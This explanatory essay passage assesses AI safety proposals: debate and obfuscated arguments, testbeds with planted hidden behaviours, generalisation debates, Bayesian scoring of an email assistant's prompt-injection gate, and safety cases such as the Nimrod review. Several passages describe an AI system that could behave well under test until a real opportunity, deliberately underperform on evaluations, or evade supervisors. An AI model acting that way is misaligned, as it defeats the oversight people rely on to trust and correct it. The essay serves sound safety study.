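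The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who checks the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to support their answers. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This showed that debate can help a judge who lacks information, but it didn't test whether debaters could mislead a judge with verbal arguments, because they could only reveal pixels.

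### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate questions, including some about physics, and found a serious problem that they described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible steps that the honest debater cannot find the wrong one, even while knowing there is one.

In arithmetic, for example, a computer can quickly show that some very large numbers are not prime without finding any of their factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides all the possible factors into a million groups, and says that none of the groups contains a factor. At least one of those million statements is false. The honest debater knows this but would have to find a factor to prove which one, and that could take longer than the age of the universe. It does not help to object that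 one of the steps must be wrong, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

The theorem still holds, since a perfect debater would find the factor, but it applies to debaters with far more computing power than anyone will have. As with the WPA2 handshake, the proof was correct but relied on an assumption that the real system did not meet. People discovered this gap by playing the debate game themselves, without a powerful AI system.

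Later theoretical work aims to give the honest side a computationally feasible strategy. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true and does not have to identify the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has trouble showing that the estimates are wrong.

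"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimated probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion much. Long chains of steps can easily break this condition. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be true, lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to about 37%. Only experience with real questions can show whether the ones people most want AI systems to answer have stable arguments.

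### Debate with language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with language models. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could see quotations that software had checked against it.

| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
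|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, four pixels (2018) | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Digit classifier, six pixels (2018) | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Language model that had not read the story (2024) | 48% | 76% |
| Person who had not read the story (2024) | 60% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were optimized to be more persuasive. This is encouraging because greater skill could have helped the dishonest side just as much.

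But the judge in this experiment lacked information, not ability. An honest debater could often settle the question with a quotation, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges and included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for a right or wrong answer. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, but less than in earlier studies.

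The mixed results matter more for the original proposal than the 88%, because it is meant to let people supervise systems that reason better than they do. When debate is used for training, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer would also have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some mistakes. Experiments on judges' accuracy support only part of this.

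### Problems with known answers

The debate experiments could produce exact scores because the researchers knew the right answers and hid information from the judge. In *Testbed evals*, Joshua Clymer recommends using this method more widely. A testbed is a problem that resembles the real one but is much easier to grade. Aerospace engineers similarly use wind tunnels and pressure chambers because launching a rocket to test each part would be too expensive.

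Researchers can test whether a technique could keep an AI system honest about questions no person can answer by using the technique to train a model on questions ten-year-olds can check, then testing the model on questions only specialists can check. To test whether a technique can detect deception, one team can plant a hidden behavior in a model and ask another team to find it using the technique. To test human supervision, researchers can train a model to delete a forbidden file without being caught, and tell everyone except the supervisors.

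A testbed lets researchers test whether a safety tool works, which is often easier than determining whether a particular AI system is safe. Testers can also count the cases the tool missed, because they know how many hidden behaviors they planted. If the tool finds nothing in a real system, either nothing was there or the tool missed something.

A test that resembles the real problem can still be misleading. One benchmark asks researchers to detect models with a planted trigger, such as a pattern that makes a model misclassify a picture. Clymer notes that one method succeeded by searching for simple patterns, which worked because most of the triggers happened to be simple. A deceptive AI system has no reason to use a simple trigger. Clymer therefore recommends varying everything that should not matter, such as the subject, the type of model and the way the behavior was planted. A tool that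 works in all those conditions deserves more trust than one with a higher score on a single benchmark.

Tests of components have a related weakness, since a component can pass without resolving the main doubt about a proposal. Guaranteed Safe AI needs a fast and accurate proof checker, but the proof checker was never likely to be the part that failed. A test is more informative when it targets the part readers doubt most. The main doubt about Scientist AI is whether the network finds rare but important theories, and for debate it is whether honest debaters can beat obfuscated arguments on hard questions.

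Tests on small models are most useful for finding flaws in a proposal. If honest debaters lose to opponents who obfuscate when both sides are weak models, the author needs a good explanation of why honesty would win when both are strong. Even if the honest debaters win, the author still has to show that the result will hold for stronger models.

### Whether results carry over to stronger systems

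Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues that empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far, even when AI systems gain new abilities. Researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013. Networks have changed greatly since then, but they are still vulnerable to them, and adversarial training is still the main partial remedy. Researchers also found early on that networks trained first on large amounts of general data need fewer examples to learn a new task. This remains true of modern language models, which can learn some tasks from a handful of examples.

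Steinhardt also cites a group of mid-twentieth-century scientists who studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought such simple organisms could not teach them much. Their work helped found molecular biology, and many later discoveries about bacteria also applied to people. One reader objected that those scientists already knew a lot about people, whereas aliens who had only ever seen bacteria might conclude that intelligent life on Earth reproduces by splitting in two.

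Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on the shutdown button, expect safety results to carry over badly to very capable systems. Soares considers three reasons a developer might trust such a system. The developer could check its plans, but people might be unable to tell whether a long DNA sequence does only what the system says it does. The developer could try to understand its reasoning, but researchers have little grasp of how trained networks think. The developer could also point to its good behavior on earlier tasks, but Soares argues that a system capable enough to be dangerous can probably tell a test from a real opportunity, and has a reason to behave well until the opportunity comes.

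Yudkowsky adds that developers cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. They have to develop their methods on systems too weak to be dangerous, and the methods then have to work the first time they are used on a dangerous system. The image classifiers had no reason to behave differently when researchers were watching, so their record is weak evidence about a system that has such a reason.

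The two sides partly agree. Steinhardt accepts that measurements would be unreliable for a deceptive AI system much smarter than people, and thinks the main task is to avoid ever training one. Soares assumes that an early system of this kind could overpower the rest of the world, and admits he has trouble picturing a slower transition. Gradual progress would give developers many chances to notice when a method stops working, because each new system would resemble the one before it. If abilities jump, the last successful test may have been on a very different system. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about how AI will develop, which no test of a single safety design can settle.

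The record of attacks on language models partly supports both sides. Vulnerability to attack carried over from image classifiers to language models, as Steinhardt would expect, but particular results often did not. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small models failed against GPT-5, and defenses with near-zero attack success rates in their designers' tests collapsed against better attackers. This suggests that a general weakness is more likely to persist than a particular measurement of safety, which weakens the case for a proposal whose evidence is a good score on a small model.

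Predictions can test both views. Steinhardt's case would be stronger if researchers ranked several safety methods on today's models, published the ranking, and found that it held for the next few generations. This evidence would be strongest if the methods dealt with deception and the later models could recognize when they were being tested. If debate works, honest debaters' advantage over dishonest ones should stay the same or grow as both become stronger and the judge does not.

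Soares and Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if methods that had worked on several generations of models suddenly failed when models reached a new level of ability. It would also be stronger if models that passed every test behaved worse when they believed nobody was checking, or if training stopped a deliberately planted bad behavior in tests but not elsewhere. These results could appear well before any catastrophe, so a critic can name them in advance instead of saying only that the dangerous system will be different.

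An author can use the same approach for a single design by publishing a forecast before each stronger model is available. For the email gate, the forecast might be that fewer than 5% of attack campaigns will succeed when a newer model runs both the assistant and the attacker. If several forecasts come true, readers have some reason to believe the next one, but less if the next model is a much larger step than the earlier ones.

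## Combining the evidence and deciding how far to trust a design

When someone has to decide what to do with the email gate, the evidence may include a theorem, some favorable reviews and a couple of attack tests. Bayes' rule, which we used earlier to calculate how far an endorsement should move a reader, can combine them. The following example uses invented numbers to show which results should change a reader's mind.

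### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed gates are sound, meaning they work as claimed within the stated threat model. The records of earlier defenses suggested starting estimates close to this 10%. A sound gate passes any given test 95% of the time and fails the other 5% because testers make mistakes, such as counting an attack that the threat model excludes.

Suppose all 1,000 gates take a static test that broken gates pass 90% of the time. About 95 sound gates and 810 broken ones pass, so the chance that a gate that passed is sound is 95/905, or 10.5%. The chance was already 10% before the test, so the reader learns almost nothing from a pass.

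If the gates instead take an adaptive test that broken ones pass only 30% of the time, 95 sound gates and 270 broken ones pass, and the chance that a passing gate is sound rises to 26%. If the gates that passed then take a second, independent adaptive test that broken ones pass 20% of the time, about 90 sound gates and 54 broken ones remain, and the chance rises to 63%.

In general, if *p* is the chance before a test and *b* is the share of broken designs that pass it, then

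chance after a pass = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)).

A failure changes the estimate much more. In the first adaptive test, 5 sound gates and 630 broken ones fail, so a gate that fails has less than a 1% chance of being sound.

The starting estimate matters too:

| Starting chance | After passing the static test | After passing one adaptive test | After passing both adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
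| 1% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 13% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 26% | 63% |
| 30% | 31% | 58% | 87% |
| 50% | 51% | 76% | 94% |

A claim that a design is secure against every possible attacker may warrant a starting probability of 1%, and it would probably still be false even if the design passed two good tests.

The hardest number to estimate is *b*. A team can measure it by building ten deliberately broken gates and counting how many the attackers fail to break. In the first year of NIST's post-quantum contest, attackers missed 12 of the 33 designs (36%) that were eventually broken, so 30% is probably optimistic for a small team with a few weeks. If broken gates pass the two adaptive tests 50% and 40% of the time, a gate that starts at 10% ends at 33% instead of 63%.

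### When two tests miss the same flaw

The 63% also depends on the second test being independent of the first. Suppose both teams use the same AI attacker and have read the same papers. A broken gate that got past the first team might get past the second 80% of the time instead of 20%. The second pass would then raise the chance that the gate works from 26% to only 29%.

Flaws that nobody knows how to look for are a worse problem. Suppose 18 of the 900 broken gates have such a flaw and pass each test as often as the sound ones do. More tests can eliminate the other 882, but they can't separate those 18 from the 100 sound gates. The chance that a surviving gate is sound therefore never rises above 100/118, or about 85%, however many tests it passes. The encryption design SIKE had a flaw of this kind for 11 years.

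A proof and an attack test together give stronger evidence than two similar tests, because they usually miss different flaws. Readers should still not count the same evidence twice. If the theorem assumes that the gate judges correctly, and the gate's author cites the attack test to defend that assumption, the theorem adds little to the test. Praise from a reviewer who has read the test results also adds little.

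### How engineers join arguments and evidence

The 63% covers only the gate's resistance to attack, but an owner wants to know whether the whole assistant is safe to use. Safety engineers answer questions like this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers often draw the argument as a chart that connects each claim to the smaller claims and evidence supporting it.

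Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method to advanced AI in six steps. For the email assistant, a developer might:

1. Define the system and its use, for example an assistant with a gate for 1,000 trial users.
2. Name the unacceptable outcomes, such as a stranger obtaining private mail.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that strangers cannot log in.
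4. Divide the system into parts small enough to analyze, such as one user's assistant and its gate.
5. Estimate the risk from each part acting alone.
6. Estimate the risk from parts acting together, for example when one assistant passes a stranger's text to another.

If two claims must both be true, the developer multiplies their probabilities:

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A | B) × *P*(B).

Suppose there is a 63% chance that the gate resists attacks, a 95% chance that all outgoing mail passes through it, and a 90% chance that the threat model includes every attacker who matters. If each figure assumes that the claims before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 54%.

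Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). The head of the security service may also vouch that it is safe (deference, which for AI means relying on a credible AI adviser). The email gate supports a control argument, while training the assistant to ignore strangers' instructions would support a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues also rate the maximum strength of each argument. Some could only supplement other arguments, some could reduce the risk enough when combined with others, and some could reduce it enough alone. None of their 16 examples got the highest rating on all three of strength, practicality and suitability for very capable systems.

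They also show how much the response to failed attacks matters. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of being caught, and the developer shuts the system down after the first one it catches. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%.

If the developer catches only 2% of attempts, this rises to 33%. Clymer and colleagues warn that attempts are not really independent, because an AI system may learn from those that nobody notices. The calculation also fits rare, serious attempts better than ordinary email attacks, since few owners would switch off their assistant every time it blocked a malicious email.

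The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* treats attackers' failure as evidence for safety only alongside an argument that they were skilled and had good reason to try. In 2024 the institute judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. It planned to sketch the argument and the evidence it would need, even if researchers had to guess many details. Anyone with an unimplemented proposal can write a similar sketch and mark which evidence is missing.

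Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed too little from safety engineering. They say an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its dangers throughout the design process, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Someone building an email assistant this way would first ask whether it needs to send mail at all, then reduce the remaining risks, and finally have a named person decide whether to accept what is left. These steps take the least work while the design is still on paper.

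### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot air pipe, most likely after overflowing during mid-air refueling. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated why the safety case had not prevented the disaster.

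The safety case listed the fire hazard as H73. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's summary, describes how the hazard was handled. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

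The safety case also contained claims that anyone who knew the aircraft could have corrected. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, it stated that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire started, but the area had none. It said the hot pipe was used only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout flights. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, while records from 1988 showed about 30 such leaks a year. It also did not identify the danger of a nearby valve releasing fuel during refueling, although experience had already shown that this could happen and that the fuel could seep back inside the aircraft.

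Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In Bayesian terms, their prior that the aircraft was safe was so high that they saw little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't. They also treated its past flights as evidence against hazards that those flights might never have triggered.

A safety case for the email assistant could fail in the same way. It might claim that the owner reviews every suspicious message, when in practice the owner approves them all without reading them. To find out, somebody would have to watch owners use the assistant.

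In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" but described many as long, obscure documents that people wrote to satisfy a rule and then never used. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues use the same name for a different proposal, in which independent experts write a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous and a regulator weighs it against the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a fair objection to the name, but experts paid to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous could still have asked to see its fire suppression system.

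It is also uncertain how much safety cases help in general, because Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence of the benefits. A reader should therefore judge the evidence inside a safety case and give little credit for its format.

### Stating doubts and assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require AI developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, and to have outside experts review the justifications. Developers who test whether an existing model is dangerous assume that they have considered every important way it could cause harm, that a model which fails their practice tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that they have drawn out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They see no current way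 to justify them fully for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a way to cause harm that no person has considered, or deliberately do badly on the test.

The gate's author could make a similar list. It might include the assumptions that the invented inbox resembles a real one, that the hired attackers were as skilled and persistent as criminals, that all outgoing mail passes through the gate, and that the model running the gate will not change. The author would list the evidence for each assumption and what would make it false.

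In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the author dismissed each defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to make an argument look rigorous. This applies to the 63% too, because an author could get a better figure by choosing a smaller *b*.

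Recent AI safety cases leave important doubts open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that Google DeepMind's case had unresolved defeaters and no analysis of how much confidence each claim needed. It advises other reviewers to decide which part of a case is weakest before they read the developer's opinion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists as an open doubt that its own example case does not derive its risk target of 1 in 10,000. Disclosing that doubt is better than hiding it, but a regulator could not yet rely on the target.

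### Matching evidence to decisions

The same evidence can be enough for one decision and far too little for another.

| Decision | Evidence that would justify it | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the design | An exact claim and a threat model | Readers' time |
| Fund further work | The claim has survived a serious search for counterexamples, and the author has named a result that would refute it | A small grant |
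| Build a prototype | A specification that a stranger could follow, a pass mark and a list of assumptions | Weeks or months of work |
| Deploy it behind other protections | A passed adaptive test by outsiders, an acceptable loss of usefulness, and other protections that fail in different ways | Whatever harm the other protections miss |
| Rely on it alone | Passes in adaptive tests by several unrelated teams, justified assumptions, a way to notice failures, and a proof where one is possible | All the harm that the design should have prevented |

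A 10% chance that a design is sound is often enough to justify testing it. If testing the gate costs $2,000 and a sound gate would be worth more than about $20,000 to its users, the test is a reasonable bet.

Relying on the gate requires a different calculation. If a sound gate brings a benefit *G* and a broken one causes a loss *L*, relying on it makes sense only when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the owner is 63% sure, the acceptable loss is at most about 1.7 times the benefit. If the loss would be ten times the benefit, the owner needs to be 91% sure. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe over a period of use, and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. If a broken design could plausibly cause a catastrophe, two passed tests are far too little evidence to meet that standard.

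Deploying the gate behind other protections is easier to justify if they don't all fail together. Suppose the gate and a rule that limits mail to known addresses each stop 90% of attacks. Together they let through 1% of attacks if they fail independently, but 10% if the same attacks defeat both. A second language model checking the first is likely to add less than a rule in ordinary code, because the two models are more likely to fail on the same attacks.

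### Who has to prove what

Barnett and Thiergart put the burden of proof on developers. They would let regulators stop development if tests find danger or if a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind reassuring results. The case for this rule is strongest when a failure would be irreversible, because proof of harm would come too late. The Nimrod is a smaller example of the same problem, since 30 years of flying had not revealed the danger clearly enough to make anyone fix it.

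Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that strict standards of evidence can also delay protection. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Companies that benefit from delay can always ask for more research, and they often control the information that researchers need. A government that acts only on existing evidence will also tend to neglect harms that are harder to measure.

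People who ask for strong evidence are also reasonably concerned that a ban based on a mistaken forecast could stop useful work and be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone rules about what developers may do. They argue that limited understanding is a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, such as registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and paying for independent risk assessments. These rules are less burdensome and produce the missing evidence.

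Most of the apparent conflict between the papers comes from not specifying who must prove what. A developer can be required to show that a system is safe before using it, while a government can require information without first proving that the system is dangerous. Both papers support requiring information, since Barnett and Thiergart's demand for a list of assumptions is such a requirement. They may still disagree about halting development, because Barnett and Thiergart would treat missing evidence as sufficient grounds for a halt, while Casper and colleagues allow for waiting.

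A demand for proof can also delay a protection. Suppose a company runs its email assistant without a gate and will keep running it whether or not it adds one. Refusing to add the gate until someone proves that it stops every attack would leave users without that protection. If a test shows that the gate stops some attacks and blocks little wanted mail, the company should probably install it. But if the company wants to use the gate to justify giving the assistant access to a bank account, it needs the much stronger evidence required to rely on the gate alone.
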